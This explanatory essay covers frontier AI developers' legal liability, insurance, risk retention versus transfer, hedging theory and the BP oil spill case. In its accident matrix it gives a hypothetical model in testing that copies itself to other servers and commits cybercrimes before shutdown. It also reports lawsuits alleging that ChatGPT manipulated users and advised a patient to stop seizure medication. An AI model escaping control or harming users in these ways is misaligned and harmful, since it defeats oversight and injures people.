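# Frontier AI Liability: Which Risks Developers Should Keep and Which They Should Transfer

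## Who pays for AI harm and how the cost can be moved

Frontier AI liability is the legal responsibility of frontier AI developers for harm connected with their models. These are the companies that train and supply the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By late 2026, bereaved families, authors, music publishers and state governments had brought claims against one or more of them.

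Insurers that specialize in AI estimate that the biggest developers could face liabilities of tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times. These insurers sell cover, which gives them a reason to estimate high, and the article doesn't show how they calculated the figure. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave investors a similar warning when it filed to go public in October 2026. It said a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole insurance industry, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

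If a developer does not pay for the harm its AI causes, the cost falls on an insurer, a business customer, taxpayers or the injured person. Anthropic could pay a good deal itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes company figures showing $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026. But the company also has to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, so it can hardly reserve all of that money for damages. A developer therefore has to decide which losses to pay from its own funds and which to transfer to others. That decision depends first on who can sue, and for what.

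### Legal claims and who can bring them

Some claimants are customers who use a model directly. Others are deployers, meaning businesses that use or build on a developer's model to serve their own customers or staff. Still others are third parties, who have no contract with the developer or the deployer, such as a novelist whose book went into the training data.

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes several routes to liability for injuries under US law. Under negligence, the claimant has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injury. Under product liability, a commercial seller is liable for injuries from the foreseeable use of a product with a defective design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings, however careful the seller was. Courts can also hold a company liable without any defect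 if it carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, one that is unusual and stays highly risky even with reasonable care. Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend that rule to AI agents, systems that act on someone's behalf with little supervision.

Claimants usually plead more than one theory of liability. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that the legal group Tech Justice Law filed three suits against OpenAI in October 2026 that included both negligence and product liability claims. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15 after conversations with ChatGPT. In the other two, the plaintiffs say that months of manipulation by the chatbot led to psychosis. Another family is suing over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy. Her parents allege that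 ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for coming off her seizure medicine, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Their lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a limit that users cannot override. They argue that the company could have done the same for prescription advice, so a safer design was available. OpenAI says that Wan used a model it has since withdrawn. None of these allegations has been proven.

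Earlier internet companies largely escaped such suits because Section 230, a 1996 provision, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. That defense looks much weaker for a company whose own model writes the words. Courts had already rejected it for chatbots by June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

Who gets sued over AI harm depends partly on what went wrong. Weil and colleagues expect liability to fall mainly on developers and providers when a system is not capable enough for its task or pursues goals that conflict with the user's. A user who deliberately uses the system to cause harm is liable, but may be judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Claimants then have a strong reason to seek compensation from the developer.

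Third parties can bring copyright claims without a physical injury. Anthropic agreed to pay authors and book publishers $1.5 billion, which *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes as the biggest copyright settlement in history. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

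Contract claims come from customers and deployers who say that the product did not do what the developer promised. They can also rest on an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's specified losses or claims. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given indemnities with no upper limit. Under an indemnity, the developer may end up paying a third party who sues the deployer.

Governments sue under consumer protection law. On October 14, 2026, eight US states filed separate complaints accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. Mint reported in *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* that they want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, and that some also want OpenAI to delete data it collected from minors. The states share counsel, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical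 passages in the complaints.

Shareholders can sue too, typically on the ground that directors ran the company badly or misled investors. This is one reason companies list their risks before selling shares, since disclosure makes it harder for an investor to claim later that the company hid a danger. Anthropic gave nearly a third of its 335-page filing to risks. But such disclosures also help injured people who sue. Product liability and punitive damages depend heavily on what a company foresaw and knew, as VandeHei and Allen point out, and AI companies have publicly described the dangers of their own technology for years. Defense lawyers will answer that the companies warned people and worked to reduce the risks.

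Some claimants do not seek money. On November 12, 2026, a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to halt frontier AI development, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Liability insurance pays damages and legal costs, but it would not restore a developer's business if a court had stopped it.

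### Trout's matrix of accidents

Legal categories do not show how large or frequent a loss is, and both matter a great deal for deciding who should carry it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) sorts accidents by whether the victim is a customer (a product accident) or a third party (a non-product accident), and by whether the harm is small and frequent or large and rare, with "large" meaning more than $100 million. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance, but the sorting does not depend on any view about how much insurance anyone should buy. The AI examples below are Trout's.

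| | Product accident: the victim is a customer | Non-product accident: the victim is a third party |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A consumer follows faulty advice from a model and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces a third party's copyrighted material |
| **Large and rare** | A coding agent that one firm supplies to another introduces a bug into a core technology platform, causing widespread shutdowns and delays | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down |

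The columns differ in what the victim could have done beforehand. A customer who distrusts a product can go elsewhere, ask for a lower price or insist on a warranty. The victims of the escaped model in the last cell had no dealings with the developer, so only the law gives them a claim against it. The rows differ in how much is known about future losses. Insurers and developers can estimate next year's cost from past records when losses are small and frequent, but there are almost no such records for rare disasters.

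Real cases do not always fit in one cell of the table. The table lists copyright as a small, frequent harm, but many authors' claims together led to a $1.5 billion settlement. The buggy coding agent would hurt both the firm that bought it and that firm's customers, who never dealt with the developer. Trout leaves deliberate harm out of the matrix because people cannot insure against their own intentional attacks, but a developer can still face a claim for failing to stop someone else's attack.

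Trout calls everything in the bottom row catastrophic. A stricter definition is a rare loss too large for ordinary insurance policies to cover. That threshold may be much higher, since the largest property and casualty policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, reach the low billions of dollars.

### How insurance works

An insurer promises to pay certain losses if they happen, in return for a fixed payment called the premium. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million in a year, independently of the others. Together they should expect about ten losses, or $100 million. A premium of $100,000 from each firm would cover that, and the insurer adds something for its expenses, its profit and the chance of a worse year than usual. Each firm pays this known amount to avoid the risk of losing $10 million.

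Insurers rarely take on the whole loss. The policyholder pays the first part, called the deductible. A per-claim limit caps what the insurer will pay for any one error or wrongful act, and an aggregate limit caps what it will pay over the whole policy period. Suppose a developer has a $1 million deductible, a per-claim limit of $5 million on top of that, and an aggregate limit of $20 million. If it loses a $12 million case, it pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $5 million, and the developer pays the remaining $6 million. If it loses five such cases in a year, the insurer pays $20 million of the $60 million and the developer pays $40 million. The part of a possible loss that a firm would pay itself is its retention. In this example, the developer retains losses both below and above the insurer's share, and those above are more dangerous because they have no cap.

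How much an insurer owes can depend on what counts as one claim. Trout gives the example of a company with a $5 million per-claim limit that suffers a data breach affecting 100,000 customers, who file 50 separate lawsuits. Because all 50 come from a single error, they count as one claim, and the insurer owes at most $5 million in total. A flaw in one AI model used by millions of people could raise the same issue on a larger scale.

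Insurers also buy insurance themselves, called reinsurance. A reinsurer takes part of the premium and agrees to pay part of the losses, often those above a set amount, which lets the insurer write bigger policies than its own funds would safely support. Reinsurers sometimes sell directly to companies too. According to the Hindustan Times article, Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, far less than the liabilities the article describes.

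A developer normally holds several kinds of policy, and each has a different purpose:

- **General liability** covers claims for bodily injury and damage to physical property. Trout's example is an AI agent built into a physical product that hurts someone.
- **Technology errors and omissions** covers claims that a technology product or service failed through negligence, for example because an agent gave wrong information or wrote faulty code. Some of these policies include intellectual property claims.
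- **Cyber** covers data breaches and attacks on computer systems. Trout thinks a few of these policies might pay if a developer's agent created a security hole or made a breach worse.
- **Directors and officers** protects executives from personal liability for how they run the company, including in suits by shareholders. Sellers reports that its cost to Anthropic is rising.

Very few of these policies mention AI. Cover under an ordinary policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI is known as silent AI cover, and the broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is covered this way. Silent cover leaves a lot of room for dispute. The Wan family's claim is for a death, which seems to fall under general liability, but the alleged cause is bad information from a software service, which seems to fall under errors and omissions. The insurer on each policy could argue that the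 other policy should pay.

### Four ways to deal with a risk

Insurance is only one way a developer can handle a possible loss. Trout's matrix includes an example of such a loss, in which a coding agent brings down a core technology platform.

The developer can reduce the risk, for example by testing the agent for longer, requiring a person's approval before it changes critical systems, or releasing it to a few customers first. This is the only one of the four options that directly makes the harm less likely or less severe. The other three determine who pays for it, which also affects how much effort people put into prevention.

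A developer can keep the risk and pay any damages from its own cash and future earnings. Some large companies do this through a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Unless the captive buys reinsurance, the money still comes from its owner.

The developer can transfer the risk, either to an insurer or by contract. Its terms of sale might cap what the deployer can recover, or require the deployer to indemnify the developer. Contracts can also move the loss to the developer, as Anthropic's uncapped indemnities do. The agreement between the two companies generally does not bind third parties, who can still sue either of them. It only determines which company reimburses the other.

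Lawmakers and courts can also move the loss from developers to deployers by making deployers liable for what their agents do, or leave it with victims by making nobody liable. Trout has argued that developers' liability for a narrow set of catastrophic non-product accidents should be "strict, limited, and exclusive." Strict means that victims need not prove carelessness, limited means that the developer's liability is capped, and exclusive means that nobody else is liable, which protects deployers. Losses above the cap fall on victims unless the government covers them. Some industry officials have asked for a similar government backstop for AI liabilities. Developers can lobby for rules like these but cannot choose them, unlike the other three options.

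A developer will usually combine these methods. In the outage case, it might test the agent, keep the first few million dollars of any loss, insure the next layer, and cap the deployer's claims by contract. If the loss exceeds what the developer, its insurers and its contract partners can pay, the people harmed bear the rest, regardless of what they are legally owed.

### Moral hazard and adverse selection

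One reason people are cautious about taking on someone else's risk is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when another party pays for the loss. A developer with full cover for outages gains less from another month of testing than one without cover. Trout notes that the problem is typically worse in liability insurance than in insurance for one's own injuries, because people who may be hurt have a reason to be careful even when insured. Deductibles help by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, and so do premiums that fall when the policyholder takes more care. Insurers may also inspect their clients and set conditions, so insurance can sometimes increase safety.

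Adverse selection, which arises before anyone signs a policy, is the tendency of the riskiest buyers to want cover most when the insurer cannot tell buyers apart. Suppose a careful developer should expect $2 million a year in claims and a careless one $10 million, and the insurer, unable to distinguish them, charges both $6 million. The careful developer would be paying three times its expected losses and may well drop out. The insurer would then have only the careless developer and would have to raise the price to at least $10 million. Trout observes that the reverse can also happen, when worried people buy cover and overconfident people go without, but it is unclear whether firms behave that way.

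## Core business risk and homogeneous risk

Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, so a company that insures everything should expect to pay in more than it gets back. Economists have therefore asked why a large company would buy protection at all. Much of their work concerns hedging, which means taking on a contract or asset that gains value when something else the company owns loses value.

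On one view, a firm should keep its core business risks and shed its homogeneous ones. A core business risk is one the firm understands better than outsiders and earns a return for bearing. A homogeneous risk, such as a change in interest rates, is one the firm understands no better than others and earns no extra return for bearing.

### Why a firm pays to shed risk

A farmer whose crop loses its value may lose the farm, so farmers have a clear reason to want protection. A large public company's losses are spread across thousands of shareholders. A shareholder who worries about oil prices can own shares in both an oil producer and a petrochemical firm, which usually gains when oil gets cheaper. The company therefore seems to have no reason to reduce this risk for its shareholders, and most finance specialists held that view until the 1970s.

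Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1993), in *Risk Management*, argue that companies have a reason to hedge because funding new investments with outside money costs more than using their own cash. Investors tend to read a share sale as a sign that the shares are overpriced, and lenders become reluctant as debts build up. In a 1994 article for managers, *A Framework for Risk Management*, they cite research showing that a company's share price falls by about 3 percent when it issues new shares, and a study in which companies cut capital spending by roughly 35 cents for every dollar of lost cash flow.

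Their example is an imaginary drug company, Omega Drug, which wants to spend $200 million on research. Half its sales are abroad, so its cash flow will be $100 million, $200 million or $300 million, with equal probability, depending on the value of the dollar. It can't borrow and doesn't want to issue shares. Spending $200 million on research would produce future income worth $290 million today, while spending $100 million would produce income worth $160 million.

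If the dollar rises, Omega has $100 million, does half the research and ends up with $160 million. If the dollar stays where it is, Omega ends up with $290 million. If the dollar falls, Omega does all the research and has $100 million left over, ending up with $390 million. The average is $280 million. If Omega signs a currency contract that pays it $100 million when the dollar rises and costs it $100 million when the dollar falls, it ends up with $290 million in all three cases. The contract breaks even on average, and the extra $10 million comes from research that Omega would otherwise have cancelled.

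An oil company needs less of this protection. Low oil prices reduce its cash flow, but they also make new wells less worth drilling, so the company needs less cash. When Froot and colleagues adapt their example to oil, the company should hedge only about half as much.

A large damages award could put a frontier AI developer in the same position as the drug company. Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A large payout would leave those costs in place and reduce the money available for the next model. If the accident also led governments to restrict AI everywhere, every developer would have fewer worthwhile investments, as oil companies do when oil prices are low, so the lost money would matter less. But if the accident hurt only one developer, its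 rivals would keep investing, and falling behind them could cost it more than the damages.

Smith and Stulz (1985), in *The Determinants of Firms' Hedging Policies*, had already given other reasons to hedge. One is the cost of financial distress. A company close to bankruptcy pays lawyers, and it may lose customers and staff who doubt it will survive. Hedging can also reduce a company's expected tax. Suppose a company has an even chance of a $200 million profit or a $100 million loss, pays 20 percent tax on profits and gets nothing back for losses. Its expected tax is $20 million. If it could lock in the average result, a $50 million profit, it would pay $10 million. The saving is smaller in the many tax systems that let companies set losses against later profits.

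Smith and Stulz also looked at managers' pay. Managers often have much of their wealth in one company and cannot spread it as shareholders can, so a manager who owns a lot of shares has a strong reason to hedge. Stock options can instead make managers more willing to take risks, because they pay when the share price rises and cost the manager nothing when it falls.

*Corporate Hedging and Shareholder Value* (Aretz and Bartram, 2009) reviews studies of companies that hedge with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something like an interest rate or a currency. It finds mixed support for these theories overall and advises caution because the studies have limitations.

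### Which risks to shed

The theories above explain why a firm might want less risk in total, but not why firms shed some risks while seeking out others. The drug company Merck, for example, has said that hedging its currency risk lets it take more risk in research.

Schrand and Unal (1998), in *Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management*, built a theory around this pattern, starting from the observation that risks come bundled. A mining company that is good at finding ore can profit from that skill only by acquiring the ore, which exposes it to changes in the metal's price. A bank that is good at judging borrowers takes on interest-rate risk with every loan.

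They next assume that more total risk is costly, for reasons such as those Froot and colleagues give. The mining company earns extra profit from its skill at finding ore but none from guessing metal prices. Price risk therefore uses up some of the total risk that the company can bear and earns it nothing.

Price risk is also cheaper to transfer. Nobody in the market has private information about it, so counterparties have little reason to fear a bad deal, and standard contracts for it trade on exchanges. The risk of finding no ore is much harder to sell. Pincus and Rajgopal, in *The Interaction between Accrual Management and Hedging*, similarly note that oil companies can hedge the price of oil in futures markets but have no comparable market for exploration risk.

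Schrand and Unal conclude that a firm should shed the risk that earns no return and take on more of the risk that does, even if it wants more risk in total. Their 1995 working paper calls core business risk "compensated" risk and homogeneous risk "hedgeable" risk.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a firm's yearly profit varies for two unrelated reasons. The core risk has a standard deviation of $8 million, which is a measure of how far results typically fall from their average, and the homogeneous risk has one of $6 million. Because the risks are independent, good luck in one sometimes offsets bad luck in the other. The total is therefore less than $14 million:

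√(8² + 6²) = √100 = 10

If the firm sheds the homogeneous risk, its total risk falls to $8 million. If it was comfortable with $10 million before, it can now expand its core business by a quarter, which raises the core risk to $10 million. The expansion also raises the homogeneous risk from $6 million to $7.5 million, and the firm has to shed all of it. Suppose the core business earned $16 million a year and its profit grows in proportion. It now earns $20 million, so the hedge is worth buying if it costs less than $4 million a year.

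The result changes if the two risks are correlated. If they tend to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.5, the total is √(64 + 36 − 48), or about $7.2 million. Paying to transfer the homogeneous risk would then raise the total to $8 million, because the firm would lose the partial offset to its core business risk.

Standard deviation is also a poor guide to rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion has a standard deviation of about $316 million, the same as a coin toss in which the firm wins or loses $316 million. A firm with $5 billion could easily afford to lose the coin toss, but the disaster would bankrupt it. Some of the largest AI liabilities are similarly unlikely and severe, so the example is little help in judging how much of them a developer can afford to keep.

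### The test on savings institutions

Schrand and Unal tested their theory on US thrifts, savings institutions that lend mostly for property. Every loan a thrift makes carries both credit risk, the chance that the borrower defaults, and interest-rate risk. Schrand and Unal treated interest-rate risk as homogeneous and credit risk as core, reasoning that lenders are good at judging borrowers.

Many thrifts were mutuals, owned by depositors who had little control over them. During the 1980s hundreds converted to stock ownership. Conversion brought in new capital, which let a thrift grow, and gave it shareholders who could reward managers with shares and options instead of a fixed salary. Both changes should have made thrifts more willing and able to take risk. If the theory is right, converted thrifts should have taken more credit risk while cutting their interest-rate risk.

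The sample was 81 thrifts that converted between 1984 and 1988, each with more than $500 million in assets. Schrand and Unal left out conversions that regulators required or that happened together with a merger, because they could not separate the thrift's own risks from those of its buyer. They compared the converting thrifts with 36 thrifts that shareholders already owned and 123 that remained mutuals. For each quarter they measured how far a converting thrift differed from the average of the established stock thrifts, so that changes affecting the whole industry would largely drop out.

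They measured interest-rate risk by comparing the assets and liabilities that would mature or change interest rate within a year. A thrift with far more short-term liabilities than short-term assets loses money when rates rise, because it has to pay depositors more before it can charge borrowers more. They measured this gap with and without derivatives. For credit risk, they used the share of a thrift's assets held as real estate investments, which generally carry a higher risk of default than mortgages.

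In the published results, the thrifts raised their total risk after conversion by hedging interest-rate risk and taking on more credit risk, as the theory predicts. In the working paper, the converting thrifts used derivatives to bring their interest-rate risk into line with that of the established stock thrifts in about five quarters, compared with about nine through changes to their loans and deposits alone.

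These results are good evidence that firms coordinate their risks, but weaker evidence that firms take more of a risk because they understand it better, since Schrand and Unal assumed that thrifts had this advantage and did not test it. Deposit insurance is another possible explanation. The federal government charged thrifts a flat premium regardless of their risk, so a thrift could take bigger gambles with depositors' money and leave much of any loss to the government. The comparison groups help control for incentives that all thrifts shared, but newly converted thrifts had more capital and more risk-seeking owners, so they were better placed to use this subsidy. Some of the apparent reward for credit risk may have been a transfer from the government, and a similar doubt applies to the profits of AI developers.

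### Two meanings of "homogeneous"

Insurers also like homogeneous risks, but they use the word to mean that many policyholders face comparable risks, which makes the average loss easier to predict and lets the insurer pool the risks. A clearer name for this is similar exposures. A risk can be homogeneous in one sense and not in the other, as the table shows.

| Risk | Does the firm understand it better than outsiders? | Can an insurer pool it? |
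|---|---|---|
| A fire in an ordinary office | No | Yes, because many firms have offices and fires are mostly independent |
| A rise in interest rates | No | No, because it hits every borrower at once |
| Wrong answers from an AI customer-service agent | The developer does | Partly, because thousands of deployers face the risk but many use the same model |
| A model that escapes during testing | The developer probably does | Hardly, because only a few companies train such models |

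Firms can easily transfer interest-rate risk without pooling it, because a borrower who fears a rise in rates can make a contract with a lender who fears a fall. Each side gains when the other loses. AI liability has no such natural counterparty, since hardly anyone gains when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. A developer can transfer it only to someone willing to lose money when the harm happens, usually an insurer or a business partner.

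Chatbot errors are not necessarily a homogeneous risk for the developer just because thousands of deployers want cover for the same errors. That demand may create an attractive market for an insurer, but the developer may still know far more about the errors than the insurer does.

### The argument for AI developers

Applied to a frontier AI developer, the theory gives an argument with four premises:

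1. The developer knows its models better than outsiders do.
2. It earns a return for bearing their risks.
3. It can pay when they go wrong.
4. Its other risks, such as changes in interest rates, are cheap to transfer.

If all four are true, the developer should keep the liability for its models and transfer the rest. The Effective Altruism Forum post *investigating an insurance for ai startup* makes this case briefly, arguing that frontier labs are poor customers for an insurer because they are big enough to go without insurance and have a large information advantage.

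Premises 1 and 2 determine whether liability for a model is a core business risk. Premise 3 depends on the developer's assets, which also affect how careful the developer is. Premise 4 depends on what insurers will cover and what outsiders can verify.

#### Does the developer know its models better?

There is a good case for premise 1. A developer trains the model, tests it before release and can see a lot about how people use it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes the risk from frontier agents as "largely unpriced and invisible." It also estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so an insurer's records of past losses soon come from systems that nobody uses.

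But a developer may know more about its models than anyone else and still not know enough to manage their risks. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic told investors it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. The company also expects to use its models increasingly to build new ones. It warned that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate," according to CBS News, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them fully. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in a share offering, so these statements may be more cautious than Anthropic's private view. Still, they suggest that Anthropic may not have the advantage in assessing its models that a mining company has in finding ore.

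Better information does not guarantee better judgment either. Trout expects overconfidence to be common among AI developers because the industry is young and full of startups. He also mentions the winner's curse, in which the most optimistic bidder wins an auction and pays too much. Similarly, if five developers are considering whether to sell an AI system that manages medication, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to go first. An insurer with less information but more caution might judge that product more accurately.

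The size of a liability also depends on much more than the model. To estimate the cost of lawsuits like the Wan family's, over ChatGPT's alleged advice on seizure medicine, OpenAI would need to know how often its models give unsafe advice about medicines, and nobody is better placed to find out. It would also need to know how courts will apply product liability to chatbots, which is still unsettled, and how much juries award for a death, which experienced insurers and trial lawyers probably know better than OpenAI does.

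Similarly, a developer facing copyright claims knows better than anyone what it used for training, but that knowledge did not let Anthropic predict the cost of its settlement with authors and publishers. Premise 1 is therefore strong for the chance that a model misbehaves but weak for the cost of a claim. A developer could reasonably keep the risk of model failure and still want an insurer's help with the legal consequences.

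#### Is the profit a return for bearing the risk?

Whether developers make a profit bears on premise 2. Anthropic reported $16.3 billion in revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Most of the loss is an accounting effect. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the notes' value rose as the company became more valuable, which counts as a loss. thezvi puts its cash flow for the same period at $3.9 billion and calls the company profitable.

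A company can make money from a risky product without earning anything for bearing the risk. A bank charges risky borrowers a higher interest rate, and part of that rate compensates it for expected defaults. Anthropic earns its revenue largely by charging for use. If a developer charges the same for a recipe as for advice about a drug dose, the price doesn't obviously include any compensation for the greater liability of the drug advice.

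One way to check whether a developer earns a return for bearing liability risk is to imagine that an insurer takes over all of its liability for a premium equal to the expected claims. If the developer's profit would stay the same, it earns no such return. Profit from a better coding model or cheaper computing would not change, and total profit would fall only if keeping the liability was itself worth something. For example, a developer may have tested its model so well that it can safely offer pharmacies a guarantee against wrong answers that rivals do not dare to match. Pharmacies may pay extra for that guarantee, just as a bank earns more by choosing its borrowers well. Schrand and Unal have this sort of return in mind, but it probably accounts for a small part of what a developer earns.

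Some of the profit may also come from harm that the developer never pays for. Suppose a product earns $50 million a year before claims and causes $60 million of harm to third parties. If the victims can prove and collect only $10 million, the developer makes $40 million. A manager following Schrand and Unal's advice would take more of this profitable risk, but the product causes a net loss of $10 million a year for the developer and the victims combined.

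Developers could reply that their customers also gain more than they pay. If customers in this example gain an extra $30 million, the product does $20 million more good than harm overall. That is a fair argument for letting the developer sell it, but the harm still falls on third parties, who don't share the customers' gain. It also does not show that the developer earned its $40 million by bearing a risk, since the third parties bore most of that risk.

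Competition can make this problem worse. Trout argues that a race for market share distorts how developers divide their research spending. He adds that safety research has large upfront costs and that many of its benefits spill over to rivals. A developer that does less of it saves money now, and the savings look just like profit from a good product.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of those its conduct materially affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This legal duty might influence its decisions, but it does not compensate anyone its products hurt. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about the risks to people other than investors and calls for a second prospectus that covers them.

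Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for product accidents, because a developer that handles the risk well can charge its customers more. It is least plausible for harm to third parties, who never agreed to a price. Developers may well be the right people to pay for that harm because they cause it and can prevent it, but that reason doesn't depend on their earning a return for bearing the risk.

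### BP and the large losses

The theory of core risk does not determine whether a firm should keep small losses or large ones. Firms usually keep small losses, which they can pay out of ordinary income, and insure large ones. In the early 1990s, however, the oil company BP chose to insure mainly its smaller losses and keep the larger ones. Doherty and Smith (2020) explain why in *Corporate Insurance Strategy*, a reprint of their 1993 article.

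Their first reason is that BP needed insurers for their services, not to protect its owners, who could spread their own investments. Insurers were better than BP at assessing and monitoring its smaller risks and at processing claims. Trout gives the same explanation for why large companies buy insurance against losses they could easily absorb.

The second reason is that the insurance market had little to offer for BP's largest risks. Insurers had less money than BP and knew less about the oil industry. They would also have based BP's premiums on its past losses. If BP had claimed $500 million and its insurers had then charged an extra $100 million a year for five years, they would in effect have lent BP the money without taking on any of the risk.

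BP later went further. About ten years after the change, Coppack reported in *Lee Coppack discusses BP's approach to risk and insurance* that the company bought only the insurance that laws or contracts required. Its insurance manager, Chris Perrott, saw no point in transferring risk to companies that were smaller and financially weaker than BP. He justified the policy by saying that BP had a good loss record, a balance sheet large enough to absorb any event, and many unrelated risks. An energy analyst Coppack interviewed did not think any single insurable event could damage a major oil company by itself, although a poor response to one could.

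On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform killed 11 workers and injured 17. Oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months, at an estimated 53,000 barrels a day, according to Insurance Times. BP's captive insurer, Jupiter, had a policy limit of $700 million and no reinsurance. In June BP promised a claims fund of $20 billion, almost 30 times that limit. By then its shares had lost almost half their value.

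The spill is a hard test of BP's policy, and the results are mixed. Doherty and Smith were probably right about the supply of insurance. Alan Fleming, a former risk manager at the chemical company ICI, told Insurance Times that BP had left the insurance market partly because it offered too little cover for environmental losses of this kind. According to the magazine, a loss on this scale would also have made insurers cut cover for energy companies and raise prices sharply. BP could probably have insured part of the cost, but it would have kept most of it under any policy it could buy.

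BP could also set up the $20 billion fund, so in this respect its size protected the victims as well as its creditors. A smaller company with the same well and captive insurer might have gone bankrupt and left the victims with very little.

The reasons BP gave for its confidence look worse. A good loss record is weak evidence about the risk of a disaster that happens once in decades. BP must have known its operations better than any insurer did, but that did not prevent the explosion. BP's share price also fell far more than would be expected if its risks were diversified and unrelated. Part of that fall reflected damage to BP's reputation and uncertainty about the final bill, neither of which ordinary liability insurance would have covered.

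The spill also showed a gap in the rule of insuring small losses and keeping large ones, because this large loss consisted of many small claims. BP insured itself, so it had to handle most of the claims from individuals and businesses, a process that Insurance & Technology's *BP Faces Challenges Self-Managing Oil Spill Claims Process* described as complex and often troubled. Doherty and Smith thought claims handling was one of the services that insurers did better. A company can hire a specialist to handle claims and still keep the loss itself. An AI developer might want to arrange this in advance, since one faulty model could lead to thousands of similar claims in a few days.

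BP preferred to insure itself, but it made one exception and bought $400 million of directors' and officers' cover, according to The Insurance Insider's *(Re)insurers face $400mn BP D&O claim*. It was Side A cover, which pays directors' and officers' own losses when the company cannot. This fits Smith and Stulz's point about managers, since a director who faces a personal lawsuit cannot spread that risk as a shareholder can.

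A frontier AI developer should be careful about copying BP, even if it has as much money. BP's third reason, that its many risks were unrelated, hardly applies to a company whose products all depend on a few closely related models. A flaw in one model could cause harm in many products at once, and later models might inherit it. BP could keep selling oil from its other wells while it paid for the spill, but a developer might have to withdraw the model whose revenue would pay the claims.

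## Verifiability of AI harms and of financial losses

Anyone who agrees to cover a developer's losses needs a way to tell when a payment is due. A fact is verifiable if someone can prove it to an outsider, such as an insurer or a court, at acceptable cost. Theories of hedging mostly assume verifiability, because anyone can look up an interest rate or the price of a metal. Harm from an AI model is often much harder to verify.

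A fact is observable if the parties to a contract know it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider, such as a judge. Suppose a hospital and its software supplier both notice that the supplier's AI agent has become worse at summarizing patients' notes. If the hospital sues, the supplier can deny the decline, and the judge will have little evidence except summaries that some staff disliked. A promise to refund the hospital "if quality falls" is therefore hard to enforce.

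Verifiable is also different from predictable. Nobody can predict a year ahead whether a hurricane will hit Miami, but it's easy to verify afterwards. AI harms can be predictable but hard to verify. An insurer might predict quite accurately that a model will give dangerous medical advice to 40 of the next million people who ask, and still be unable to prove which patients fell ill because of it. Insurers need both, because they use predictions to set prices and proof to pay the right claims.

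### Four things to prove

Suppose a developer guarantees a chain of pharmacies against wrong answers about drug doses and buys insurance to cover the guarantee. A patient falls ill. Up to four things may now need proof:

1. **The event happened.** The model gave a wrong dose, and the patient took it.
2. **The insured's model caused the harm.** The patient might have fallen ill anyway, or the pharmacist might have misread a correct answer.
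3. **The size of the loss.** Hospital bills are easy to add up, but lost earnings and suffering are not.
4. **The care the insured took.** The developer may or may not have tested the model on drug doses before it offered the guarantee.

Liability insurance usually pays even when the policyholder was careless, since carelessness is a large part of what people insure against. Care still affects whether a victim wins a negligence suit and how much the insurer charges, and it can affect whether the insurer pays at all. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, the insurance lawyer David Halbreich discusses insurers that ask AI companies for test records and evaluation results and then make the answers part of the policy. A wrong answer can give the insurer a reason to refuse a claim. Halbreich advises companies to limit such refusals to important misstatements that somebody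 knew were false. He also points out that a risk manager can vouch more easily for a company's rules than for whether its staff follow them.

### How financial contracts avoid the hard questions

Financial contracts usually need much less proof. In an interest-rate swap, one party pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and receives a floating rate that follows the market. A party paying a fixed 4 percent on $100 million receives a net $1 million for the year if the floating rate is 5 percent. In a credit default swap, the seller compensates the buyer if a named company fails to pay its debts. Investors in a hurricane bond lose some or all of their money to the bond's sponsor, often an insurer or a government, if a storm meets conditions set in advance.

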